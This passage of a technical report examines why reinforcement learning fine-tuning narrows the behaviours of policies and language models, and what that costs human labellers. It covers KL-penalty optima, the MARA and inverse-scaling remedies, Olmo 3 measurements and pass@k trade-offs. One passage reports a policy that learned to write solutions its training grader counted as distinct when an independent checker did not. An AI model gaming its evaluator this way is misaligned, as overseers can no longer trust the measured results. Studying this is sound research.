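Even when the ratios between behaviours stay the same, however, their shares of all runs can change. In the invented room with three exits, the base policy took the left, middle and right exits in 25%, 25% and 10% of runs and failed in the rest. If every exit earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, then at small β the optimum is about 42%, 42% and 17%. The right exit becomes more common because the probability that went to failures is now divided among the exits, so collecting examples of it takes fewer runs.

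In the invented fine-tuned policy, the right exit falls to 1% and the left exit rises to 44%, which requires the odds between them to shift by a factor of about 18. With β at 0.01, a reward gap of 0.029 is enough to cause that shift. If the reward comes from a Bradley-Terry model, a gap of this size means the model predicts that labellers will prefer the left-exit run 50.7% of the time. A reward model could easily pick up an error that small by chance, yet the error would remove nine in ten of the wanted runs.

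The penalty strength, β, also determines which behaviour is more common when the rarer one earns more reward. Suppose the right exit earns 0.1 more than the left. At the optimum, the two are equally common when β is 0.1 / log 2.5, or about 0.11. With a stronger penalty the left exit remains more common, and with a weaker one the right exit becomes more common. A weak penalty can therefore help once the reward reflects what someone wants, but until then it amplifies any accidental differences in the reward.

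*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It includes a proof that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse, because the best policy gives some probability to every action that the reference policy could take. This guarantees a nonzero probability, but one that can still be far too small to matter. A behaviour that starts out as common as its rival and ends up 22,000 times less likely would appear about once in 22,000 runs. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness directly, has the same weakness because it is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.

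### Why common behaviours can grow faster

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers in all but one of the ordinary runs. That answer was usually 1, which the base policy already favoured.

The formula for the optimum does not fully explain this. It predicts that the two answers, given equal rewards, will keep their original ratio, so neither should vanish, and it doesn't predict that a run will settle on the less likely one. The explanation must also include how training changes the policy over time.

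Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse that movement in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a policy that chooses directly among a list of outcomes. Each outcome has an adjustable number, called a logit, and a softmax makes the outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Training increases the expected reward by following its gradient in very small steps.

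An outcome's advantage, *a*, is its reward minus the policy's current average. The gradient changes each logit at a rate of *p* × *a*, because the policy samples an outcome, and so has the chance to reinforce it, in proportion to its probability *p*. The ratio between two outcomes therefore changes as follows:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one has the larger product of probability and advantage, so its probability grows relative to the other's. That makes its product larger still. Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising expected reward causes collapse, even when exploration is perfect and the outcomes are equally good.

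A small case shows how far the argument goes. Suppose a policy starts with a common good behaviour at 50%, a rare good behaviour at 10% and a worse one at 40%. The good behaviours earn 1 and the worse one earns 0. Both good behaviours then have an advantage equal to the worse one's share, so the logarithm of their ratio grows at a rate of

$$p_{\text{worse}} \times (p_{\text{common}} - p_{\text{rare}})$$

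The drift continues as long as the worse behaviour has some probability. If there were only two behaviours and both earned the same reward, their advantages would be zero and their probabilities would not change. Under this rule, equal rewards therefore lead to collapse only if the policy also has a worse behaviour to improve on.

The result also depends on how the gradient is followed. The natural gradient measures each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, rather than its logits. With this method, the logarithm of the ratio changes at a rate of *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, which is zero for equally good behaviours. The table compares the two rules when the worse behaviour has fallen to 1%.

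| | Start | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good behaviour | 50% | 96.1% | 82.5% |
| Rare good behaviour | 10% | 2.9% | 16.5% |
| Worse behaviour | 40% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Common runs per rare run | 5 | 33 | 5 |

Both policies now succeed 99% of the time. The rare good behaviour's share of runs has fallen by more than two-thirds under the plain gradient and risen under the natural gradient. To find an example of it, someone would need to watch an average of about 34 runs from the plain-gradient policy, or six from the natural-gradient policy.

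The paper's abstract describes the ratio as changing in line with the difference in rewards, which is the natural-gradient rule. The paper's theorem uses the plain-gradient rule, and only that rule produces drift between equally good outcomes. The drift therefore comes from combining expected reward with a plain gradient on softmax logits, not from expected reward alone. In this example, the ratio also diverges more slowly than the exponential growth Sinha and colleagues describe. The drift weakens as the worse behaviour disappears, and the ratio eventually grows with roughly the square root of training time.

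Large networks follow neither rule exactly, because their outcomes share parameters and their training algorithms rescale and limit the updates. The calculation shows that a rare good behaviour can become less likely even when the reward has no faults, but it doesn't predict how much less likely in a real system.

### How the two accounts fit together

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the policy that training with a KL penalty eventually produces, which is compatible with Sinha and colleagues' account of how a policy changes during training on reward alone. In the example with three behaviours, adding a KL penalty would eventually bring the two good ones back to their original ratio of five to one. But when β is small, the penalty pulls only weakly towards that ratio, and developers usually stop training once the success rate levels off, so people usually sample from a policy that has not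 yet returned to it.

Dymetman provides direct evidence for this. In a miniature language model that could represent the optimum exactly, training with a small β still collapsed towards a single valid answer. Sampling noise did not cause the collapse, because the gradients were exact. Instead, the early push towards valid answers moved the policy into a narrow region before the penalty could spread it out again. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially.

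Models that cannot represent the optimum do worse. Dymetman used sequences of three symbols, each drawn from a set of three, and counted a sequence as valid if its first and last symbols matched, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chose each symbol based only on the previous one, so its choice of the last symbol could not depend directly on the first. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The restricted model could easily produce valid sequences by repeating a symbol, but it could not cover all nine without also producing invalid ones.

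Sampling noise also narrows policies. Suppose two equally good behaviours each have a 50% share, and a batch of 16 runs happens to contain ten of one and six of the other. If training reinforces every run equally, the policy shifts towards the first behaviour, and the next batch is sampled from the shifted policy, with nothing to restore the even split. A behaviour with a 1% share is even more easily lost, because 85% of batches this size would not contain it.

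Huang and colleagues argue mathematically that when a model trains repeatedly on its own samples, its expected probabilities hardly change at each step, but its expected entropy falls, provided that entropy curves downwards along the possible updates. When they instead penalised every sample equally, entropy still fell on average, as their theory predicted, even though penalising common answers most often might be expected to spread the policy out. Standard methods that subtract an average reward reduce the noise in these updates, and in their experiments they also slowed the loss of entropy.

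### Changing the reward to preserve variety

If the usual optimum is too narrow, one response is to define a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode-anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. It sets a threshold for good trajectories and picks as an anchor, *z*, the good trajectory that the reference policy finds most probable. Every good trajectory *y* then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(y)}$$

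The second term is a bonus for being rare under the reference policy. Putting the new reward into the formula for the optimum cancels ρ(*y*), so every good trajectory has the same probability. The adjustment can be small. If the left and right exits were single trajectories with reference shares of 25% and 10%, and β were 0.01, the right exit would need only 0.009 more reward than the left to be equally likely.

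In the task of choosing 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give both answers about equally often while still earning nearly full reward. The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on open-ended questions. Ordinary training reduced the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.01 to 3.88, while the two versions of MARA reached 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. The MARA versions also scored higher on a separate reward model, at 1.45 and 1.60 against 1.28. However, a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 for the base policy to about 0.19 after every kind of training.

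MARA equalises the probabilities of individual acceptable trajectories, without accounting for types of behaviour. If one type includes ten times as many acceptable trajectories as another, it will still be ten times as common. Results from drug design are consistent with this. Applying MARA to a model that generates molecules raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task, but did not improve a measure of how many broadly different structures they covered.

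Sinha and colleagues work at the level of outcomes instead. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, cancelling the factor that favours common outcomes. The ratio between two outcomes then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = (r_i - r_j) - (p_i - p_j) \sum_k r_k$$

When rewards are equal, the first term disappears and the second brings the probabilities closer together. Training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so mediocre outcomes keep a substantial probability unless their reward is close to zero. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5, the probabilities would be 40%, 40% and 20%.

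The method estimates probabilities by counting outcomes within a group of answers sampled for the same prompt. The researchers added it to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that scores each answer relative to the rest of its group. They tested GRPO with and without the method on puzzles with a known list of valid solutions, using a four-billion-parameter language model, and measured the share of those solutions that each trained model found.

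| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring cause and effect | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 32% | 90% |
| Finding logical rules | 10% | 61% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, though on different tasks. The drug-design results are harder to interpret. On one task, Sinha and colleagues report that the standard method found about one high-scoring molecule and theirs found 1,478. But GX-Chen and colleagues found 5,433 with the same standard method on a task of the same name, so the gap between the two methods must depend heavily on the set-up.

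Inverse scaling also preserves diversity only between outcomes that someone has defined as distinct. In a grid with two equally good destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven, a policy trained with ordinary GRPO went to the first in nearly all runs. With inverse scaling, the policy kept reaching both destinations but still settled on a few of the available paths to each.

### Changing what the policy has to match

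Other methods keep the rewards unchanged and change the penalty or the target. For tasks with right and wrong answers, a natural target is the base policy with its wrong answers removed, which has perfect accuracy and preserves the relative probabilities of the correct answers. Dymetman shows that the optimum of the usual objective approaches this target as β shrinks, though training may collapse before reaching it. He argues for minimising the forward KL divergence from the target to the policy, because it heavily penalises missing any correct answer.

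*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety in language models to the standard divergence. According to Dymetman, the alternatives the paper tests improve success both on a single attempt and over many attempts.

This is compatible with the finding by GX-Chen and colleagues that replacing the usual KL penalty with a forward one does not guarantee diversity, because the two proposals use forward KL differently. The one they tested keeps the reward and uses forward KL to measure distance from the reference policy, so equally rewarded behaviours keep the ratio they had under that policy. The other uses forward KL to measure distance from a target that already contains every correct answer.

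Training a limited model to cover every correct answer can make it produce many wrong ones. In the three-symbol example, the best policy by forward KL was more varied but produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, hardly more than the base policy's 35%. The standard objective reached nearly 100% by removing almost all variety.

Huang and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off with a conditional KL penalty. It applies only to the relative probabilities of correct answers, so the policy can move away from wrong answers without penalty. For each correct answer in a batch, the method calculates how much more probable the answer has become than under the reference policy, and penalises only the difference between that increase and the average increase among correct answers.

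In one experiment, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on competition mathematics. A conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary penalty of strength 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy. Without any penalty, the model did well on problems similar to its training data, but its performance over many attempts collapsed on a much harder set.

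*SAGE* describes a method that reshapes the reference policy to favour less common lines of reasoning at points where several look plausible. This addresses the ratio problem directly, because an optimum that preserves the reference policy's ratios will be more balanced if the reference policy is more balanced.

### The reward has to recognise the behaviour first

Methods that preserve variety among good behaviours need a way to identify those behaviours. MARA adjusts only trajectories above its reward threshold, and the conditional penalty protects only correct answers. Inverse scaling multiplies an outcome's existing reward, so an outcome with zero reward stays at zero however rare it is. Correct responses to a mathematics problem can be identified if the answer is known, but people who are collecting labels to teach a policy what they want don't yet have a reward that identifies the behaviour.

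A rough reward can help in the meantime. A program can easily detect when an agent reaches any jumppad, and rewarding all three equally could preserve runs to the right jumppad before anyone asks for them. This would not work for a careful style of driving or a new kind of joke, which no existing check can identify. If the rough reward scores the wanted behaviour even slightly below its alternatives, ordinary training with a weak penalty will make that behaviour rarer.

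The behaviour also has to appear during training. The game agent shows it in about one in 200 runs from the right-hand spawn points, so only about 8% of groups of 16 such runs would contain an example to reinforce. Posterior behavioural cloning could make the behaviour more frequent without any reward, but it widens the choice of actions wherever demonstrations are scarce, regardless of which new actions someone will later want.

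## How much do language models narrow, and can the lost behaviour still be drawn out?

The training objectives make narrowing likely, but they don't determine how much a real model narrows. The most detailed measurements come from Olmo 3, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these copies, each with seven billion parameters, sampling 16 answers per prompt from each on 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing stories. The fully fine-tuned versions kept little more than a third of the base model's variety in meaning. Whether this loss matters depends on what disappeared and whether a different prompt can bring it back.

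### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Three lines of Olmo 3 come from the same base policy. The Think line, which reasons at length before answering, first trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The Instruct line started from that supervised version of Think and trained on 2.2 million examples with more varied sources and no reasoning text. Both lines then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base policy.

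The table shows how much each stage changes the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base policy's distance.

| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | Skipped |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | Skipped |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| **Retained** | **38%** | **34%** | **93%** |

Instruct's 38% loss is measured from the base policy, although its training began from the supervised Think model, which had already lost 62%. Supervised fine-tuning on the broader data therefore raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level, and DPO then removed most of that gain. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss of diversity to its having only two teachers. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data because Instruct started from Think.

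The RL-Zero policies improved much less than Think and Instruct, and much of the variety behind their 93% may have survived because training changed them so little. On school mathematics, they got 50% to 61% of single attempts right, about as many as the base policy and far fewer than Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base policy's only about half the time, while it preferred Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time.

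In an earlier study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) placed the loss at a different stage. They had a seven-billion-parameter model write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. After reinforcement learning on human preferences, the summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. A measure of how often the summaries contradicted each other showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on instruction following also showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

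Kirk and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, not with the base policy, so their results cannot show how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed. They also found that a stronger KL penalty lowered both performance and the variety of summaries for a given post.

### Removing wrong answers is not a loss

A policy that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers. They measured the average distance in meaning between all 16 answers and between the correct ones only. For example, if the distance fell by 0.20 for all answers and by 0.12 for correct ones, 60% of the fall would count as narrowing among correct answers, and the rest would come from removing errors.

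Narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the fall on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. Even on that last set, Think's correct programs were much alike by a measure of program structure.

Narrowing is a loss only when correct answers disappear, because somebody might have preferred one of them. Removing wrong answers saves labellers the time of reading them.

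The separation works only on tasks where a program can check the answers. Some of the largest losses were on tasks where it can't. Think lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested subjects, which has no answer key that would show how much of the lost diversity was worth keeping.

### Why one try can improve while many tries get worse

On school mathematics, all the Olmo 3 models solved nearly every problem within sixteen attempts. The pattern can be different with harder problems and more attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base policies with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a program rewards each correct attempt. In one run, success on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within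 256 attempts steadily fell. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base policy solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

The two measures can move in opposite directions because they weight problems differently. If a policy solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

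Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 40% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.01%. Average success on one attempt more than doubles, from 20.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the model is practically certain to solve the first problem both before and after training, but its chance of solving the second falls from 92% to 2.5%, so the average drops from 96% to 51%.

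Yue and colleagues raised the trained policy's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base policy's. This helped slightly, but the trained policy still did worse than the base policy. Adding a small KL penalty left single-attempt success about the same and made success within 128 attempts much lower. They concluded that this kind of training makes a policy better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones.

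### How real is the fall?

The gap at large *k* depends on a small number of problems, so noise can easily look like a fall. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine published models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one model passed a test for both a gain at small *k* and a loss at large *k*, and it passed narrowly. None passed after a correction for multiple testing. Limits on answer length also distorted the results, because base policies write longer answers and reach the limit more often.

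Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 new competition problems with a generous length limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base policy at somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. For two models with seven billion parameters, the results did not support any such loss.

The losses were concentrated in a few problems. The base policy solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. Each of the two small models went from occasionally solving 33 of the 1,060 problems to never solving them, and excluding those 33 eliminated the overall loss. On average, training improved performance on the other hard problems.

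Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute such losses to training too long on problems the policy can already solve. Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of about 1/8, and at that rate the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts (pass@256) is almost 1. More training on the problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it concentrates the policy on its most frequent solutions.

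Their results fit this account. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average single-attempt success on two hard test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, success within 256 attempts rose above the base policy's.

This argument puts slightly too much weight on a single success. If a model solves a problem on 0.5% of attempts, it has about a 4% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, but only a 72% chance in 256. Chen and colleagues allow for this in their method, which gives most weight to problems with no successes and a little to those with one. On Minerva, the method raised single-attempt success from 24.4% to 37.1% and left pass@256 nearly unchanged at 81.1%, while a basic reinforcement learning method lowered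 pass@256 to 72.4%.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, also traces the losses to problems that the base policy rarely solves, because small training groups seldom contain a correct attempt to reinforce. Keeping the policy close to the base on those problems, while training normally on the rest, improved success both with a single attempt and with many.

Other results show no overall loss. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model that writes formal specifications for programs solved 96.3% of problems within 256 attempts after reinforcement learning, up from 85.7% before. It solved 33 problems that it had missed before training, and failed on only one that it had previously solved. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports gains over a small base model at every number of attempts up to 32, though a loss may appear with more attempts.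 In an experiment by Yang, four reinforcement learning runs fell behind their base policy only after about 200 attempts.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the strongest theoretical claim. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats training as a reweighting of a fixed set of strategies shared across problems, and argues that every gain in success on one attempt lowers success over many attempts. Either the loss in the specification task appears only after 256 attempts, or training there did more than reweight the model's existing strategies. The second explanation is possible. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base policy had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although more problems stopped being solvable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that an accurate reward with sufficiently frequent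 feedback can teach behaviours to which the base model gave almost no probability.

Reinforcement learning does not always reduce what a model can do in many attempts, and where it does, the average loss can be small. In Yang's four runs, the trained models made large gains on single attempts, but with many attempts they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems out of 3,000 than the original models. A small average loss still does not help someone who needs examples of a behaviour that has vanished.

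### More variety may only mean more phrasing

A policy may solve more problems when given many attempts yet use fewer approaches, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. They also tested three training methods designed to preserve variety by rewarding differences in meaning, wording or equations.

None of the three methods restored the average number of approaches among sixteen correct solutions to the base policy's level. In the three-billion-parameter model, they averaged 1.85, 1.52 and 1.88 approaches, compared with 1.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.30 for the base policy. In a seven-billion-parameter model, all three averaged fewer approaches than ordinary reinforcement learning. The method that rewarded differences in wording made the text more varied, but 81% of that gain came from solutions that shared an approach.

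Directly rewarding distinct approaches did even worse. Lee and colleagues used one language model to group solutions by approach during training and another to check the results independently. The first model's count of approaches fell by 18%, while the second's fell by 38%. The policy had learned to write solutions that the first model counted as distinct but the second did not.

A batch of answers can therefore look varied and still give labellers nothing new to compare. A labeller looking for a geometric proof may read sixteen rewordings of the same algebraic one, and a reward model trained on those comparisons will learn about wording.

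### Gone, or no longer the default?

A behaviour that never appears in ordinary samples may still appear on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, where a model rarely expresses a view unless asked, from loss of steerability, where it no longer expresses the view even when explicitly asked.

Three language models were trained on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring individual choice and one favouring the group. Each run trained a model towards only one side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became harder to steer towards the other side, including on topics absent from training. DPO and reinforcement learning had both effects too, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse.

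The loss appeared later in free-text answers than in multiple-choice ones. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it in their own words. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a view seem lost when a writing task would still produce it.

Dierking and colleagues then asked whether the models were refusing the request or failing to understand it. They showed a model the same question and description of a view, and asked only which answer matched the view. In most cases where steering failed, the model also got this wrong. Next, they briefly trained versions of Llama 3.1 that had almost entirely lost the ability to follow the opposing view, using only matching questions. Both matching and steering rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default.

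Such a quick recovery suggests that the training had made the behaviour inaccessible without erasing it. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because the matching and steering prompts were worded alike, and the models may have transferred what they learned from one to the other. The one-sided training was also more extreme than most real fine-tuning, but *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current fine-tuning methods can reduce steerability too.

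Some lost behaviour is hard to draw out even with more help than any ordinary prompt gives. Yang took problems that one model had stopped solving, gave it the opening of a correct solution, and let it continue. The model never reached the right answer from the first 128 tokens (pieces of words), and it succeeded in only 17% of attempts from 4,096 tokens, which in many cases was nearly the whole solution. It usually went back to the same wrong answer, sometimes after writing the step that should have ruled that answer out.

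Prompts can recover much of the lost variety in answers to open-ended questions. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters covered 6% of the possible answers to a set of simple questions when it gave one answer, and about 97% when asked to list as many as 1,000. Prompting may not recover all of it, since *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) found that restoring some of a model's original layers added variety even when the prompt already asked for a range of answers.

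Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse in Olmo 3's variety cannot be undone only by changes made when the model is used. They tested this narrowly, by stopping the Think model from reasoning before it answered. This lowered accuracy and recovered almost no variety, but they did not ask the model for alternatives.

The difference greatly affects labelling costs. If a behaviour appears in 1% of ordinary answers, people must read 100 on average to find one example. If a prompt raises the rate to 90%, they need to read only about 1.1, however rare the behaviour is without the prompt.

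If no prompt restores a lost behaviour, the number of answers someone must read to find one example can be too high to measure. Yang sampled 4,352 answers to each of 22 problems that one model had stopped solving, and 13 of the problems still had no correct answer. The base policy had solved each of those 13 at least once in 256 attempts. The fine-tuned model's true success rate on each could be zero or as high as about 0.07%, and at 0.07% someone would have to read about 1,450 answers per correct one.

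A small trial can often distinguish the two situations before labelling begins. If an explicit request produces the behaviour at least 10% of the time, 30 samples will include an example in about 96% of trials or more. This test won't work on the game agent from *Bleeding Edge*, which responds to the screen and takes no instructions, so nobody can ask it to go from a right-hand spawn point to the right jumppad.

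## How many labels does a rare behaviour cost?

When a policy can't produce a desired behaviour on request, people have to run it until the behaviour appears. For the game agent's missing right-hand runs, the average wait is more than two working days of watching. Counting comparisons instead of examples can hide this wait, because a handful of runs can supply a hundred comparisons.

### The average wait and its spread

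Suppose each trajectory shows the desired behaviour with probability *p*, independently of the others, and let *w* be the average number of trajectories up to and including the first example. The first trajectory always counts as one. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the wait starts again from the beginning, so

$$w = 1 + (1-p)\,w, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \frac{1}{p}$$

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of trajectories, finding each example takes 1/*p* trajectories on average, so finding *k* examples takes *k*/*p*. A hundred examples take about 333 trajectories at a rate of 30%, 1,000 at 10% and 10,000 at 1%.

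The actual number has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(1-p)}}{p}$$

Finding 100 examples of a behaviour that occurs in 10% of trajectories takes 1,000 trajectories on average, with a standard deviation of about 95, so a budget of 1,200 will nearly always be enough. Small searches are much less predictable relative to their average length. Finding a single example takes ten trajectories on average, but about half of searches end within seven and one in twenty takes more than 28.

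If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of trajectories, the chance of finding no example in *n* trajectories is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of words that language models know but often fail to produce, uses this formula to choose its sample size. A word that a model produces 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples and a 12% chance of not appearing in 20. If a word doesn't appear in 20 samples, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/*n*.

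A sample with no examples of the behaviour therefore sets a minimum budget but no maximum. If the rate is at most 14%, collecting 100 examples will take at least 700 trajectories on average, and it could take 70,000.

According to *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), any success rate below 1/*n* will probably look like zero when only *n* samples are drawn. This is slightly too pessimistic near the threshold, because at a rate of exactly 1/*n* the chance of seeing no success is about 37%. The researchers drew at least 16,384 samples per problem, then continued until they had ten successes or 32,768 samples. With ten successes, the estimated rate still has a relative error of roughly a third.

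Someone who has not yet decided which behaviour they want may need to see every type at least once. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) connects this to the coupon-collector problem of how many random draws it takes to complete a set. Repeats become more likely as the set fills up, so with 24 equally common types, as in Jia and colleagues' obstacle course, seeing every type takes 91 runs on average.

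When the types are unequal, the average number of runs needed to see every type is at least 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the rarest type. In the invented room, seeing all three exits takes an average of 12 runs from the base policy and 100 from the fine-tuned one. The wait for the right exit accounts for almost all of those 100 runs.

### Hours of watching in the game

Jelley and colleagues stopped each *Bleeding Edge* episode after 100 steps, at ten steps a second, so a run lasts about ten seconds at most. Nobody had to watch the runs, so the study doesn't report viewing hours. The hours below are calculated from its figures.

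If a behaviour appears in 30% of runs, collecting 100 examples takes 333 runs, or 56 minutes of watching. At 10%, it takes 1,000 runs, or 2.8 hours. The policies reached the left jumppad in roughly 30% of runs with pre-training and 10% without, so skipping pre-training would have added nearly two hours for a labeller who wanted 100 examples of that jumppad.

The missing combination, from a right-hand spawn point to the right jumppad, takes far longer to label. If 30% of runs go to the right jumppad and 1% of those start on the right, the combination appears in 0.3% of runs. Finding 20 examples then takes about 6,700 runs, or 18.5 hours of watching, compared with 11 minutes for 20 examples of the left jumppad.

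Starting every run on the right doubles the rate and halves the time to a little over nine hours, which is an easy saving if you know which starting point matters.

These figures may be too low. The right jumppad's share was probably nearer 20% than 30%, in which case collecting 20 examples would take 10,000 runs and 28 hours of watching. The 1% is also uncertain, because it probably reflects only a few runs. If three runs in 1,000 showed the combination, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.6 to 8.8 per 1,000, and the watching could take between 6 and 90 hours.

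### Random pairs and the contrast they need

A comparison can directly teach a reward model to favour the desired behaviour only if one trajectory shows it and the other does not. In a random pair, the first may show it and the second not, or the reverse. Each has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the share of pairs with this contrast is

$$2p(1-p)$$

The share of contrasting pairs peaks at 50%, when half of all trajectories show the behaviour. For rare behaviours it is close to 2*p*, because either trajectory in a pair can show the behaviour. The table shows how much labelling it takes to collect 100 contrasting pairs if a labeller watches a new random pair of ten-second trajectories each time.

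| Rate of the desired behaviour | Pairs with the contrast | Pairs needed for 100 contrasts | Watching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 238 | 1.3 hours |
| 10% | 18% | 556 | 3.1 hours |
| 1% | 2% | 5,051 | 28 hours |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | about 16,700 | 93 hours |

When the desired behaviour occurs at a rate of 1%, 98% of random pairs contain no example of it, so nearly all the labels concern something else. Those pairs can still help train a reward model on qualities such as smoothness.

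Showing labellers more continuations at once does not solve this. Ziegler and colleagues showed four at a time. If 1% of continuations had the desired behaviour, showing four instead of two would raise the chance of including an example from about 2% to about 4%, but the labeller would also have twice as many to read.

### A hundred comparisons from fifteen runs

Reusing runs across pairs seems to avoid the extra labelling time. Fifteen ten-second runs take only two and a half minutes to watch and form 105 pairs, enough for the smallest set of comparisons in the game study. Jelley and colleagues estimate that labelling 100 comparisons would take less than an hour. That estimate would allow for the labeller to rewatch both runs for every pair, which would take 33 minutes.

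But the fifteen runs may not include the desired behaviour, in which case none of the 105 comparisons can favour it. If the behaviour occurs in 30% of runs, the chance that all fifteen lack it is 0.7¹⁵, or 0.5%. That chance rises to 21% at a rate of 10%, and to 86% at 1%.

At a rate of 10%, there is also a 34% chance that the fifteen runs contain exactly one example. All 14 contrasting pairs then include that run. If it was also the fastest, or the only one from its spawn point, we cannot tell from the labels whether it won because of its exit, its speed or its start.

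Many comparisons also follow from others. If a consistent labeller prefers A to B and B to C, asking about A and C adds nothing. About 40 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right order of fifteen runs among the 15! possible ones. For 1,000 runs the number is about 8,500, under 2% of the 499,500 possible comparisons. All of those comparisons together contain only 1,000 facts about which jumppad was reached, one for each run.

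Real labellers are inconsistent, so extra comparisons do help to average out their mistakes.

Ranking five runs as a group gives about 1.4 bits of information per run watched, nearly three times as much as judging runs in pairs. Five runs have 120 possible orders, so a full ranking carries 6.9 bits. Jelley and colleagues calculate a fourfold gain, or two bits per run, because they count the ranking's ten comparisons as if they were independent.

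We can also calculate how much reuse helps when examples are scarce. Suppose someone uses the comparisons to estimate how the desired runs differ from the others in some feature, such as speed, that has the same variance σ² in both groups. The left-hand side below is the variance of the estimated difference when *m* of the *n* runs are desired, and the right-hand side is the variance from *N* independent contrasting pairs.

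$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n-m}\right) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{2m(n-m)}{n}$$

Ten desired runs among 1,000 give 9,900 pairs of one desired and one undesired run, but these provide only about as much evidence as 20 independent pairs. Using each desired run once would give ten independent pairs. For this purpose, reusing the desired runs can at most double the evidence, however many undesired runs are added.

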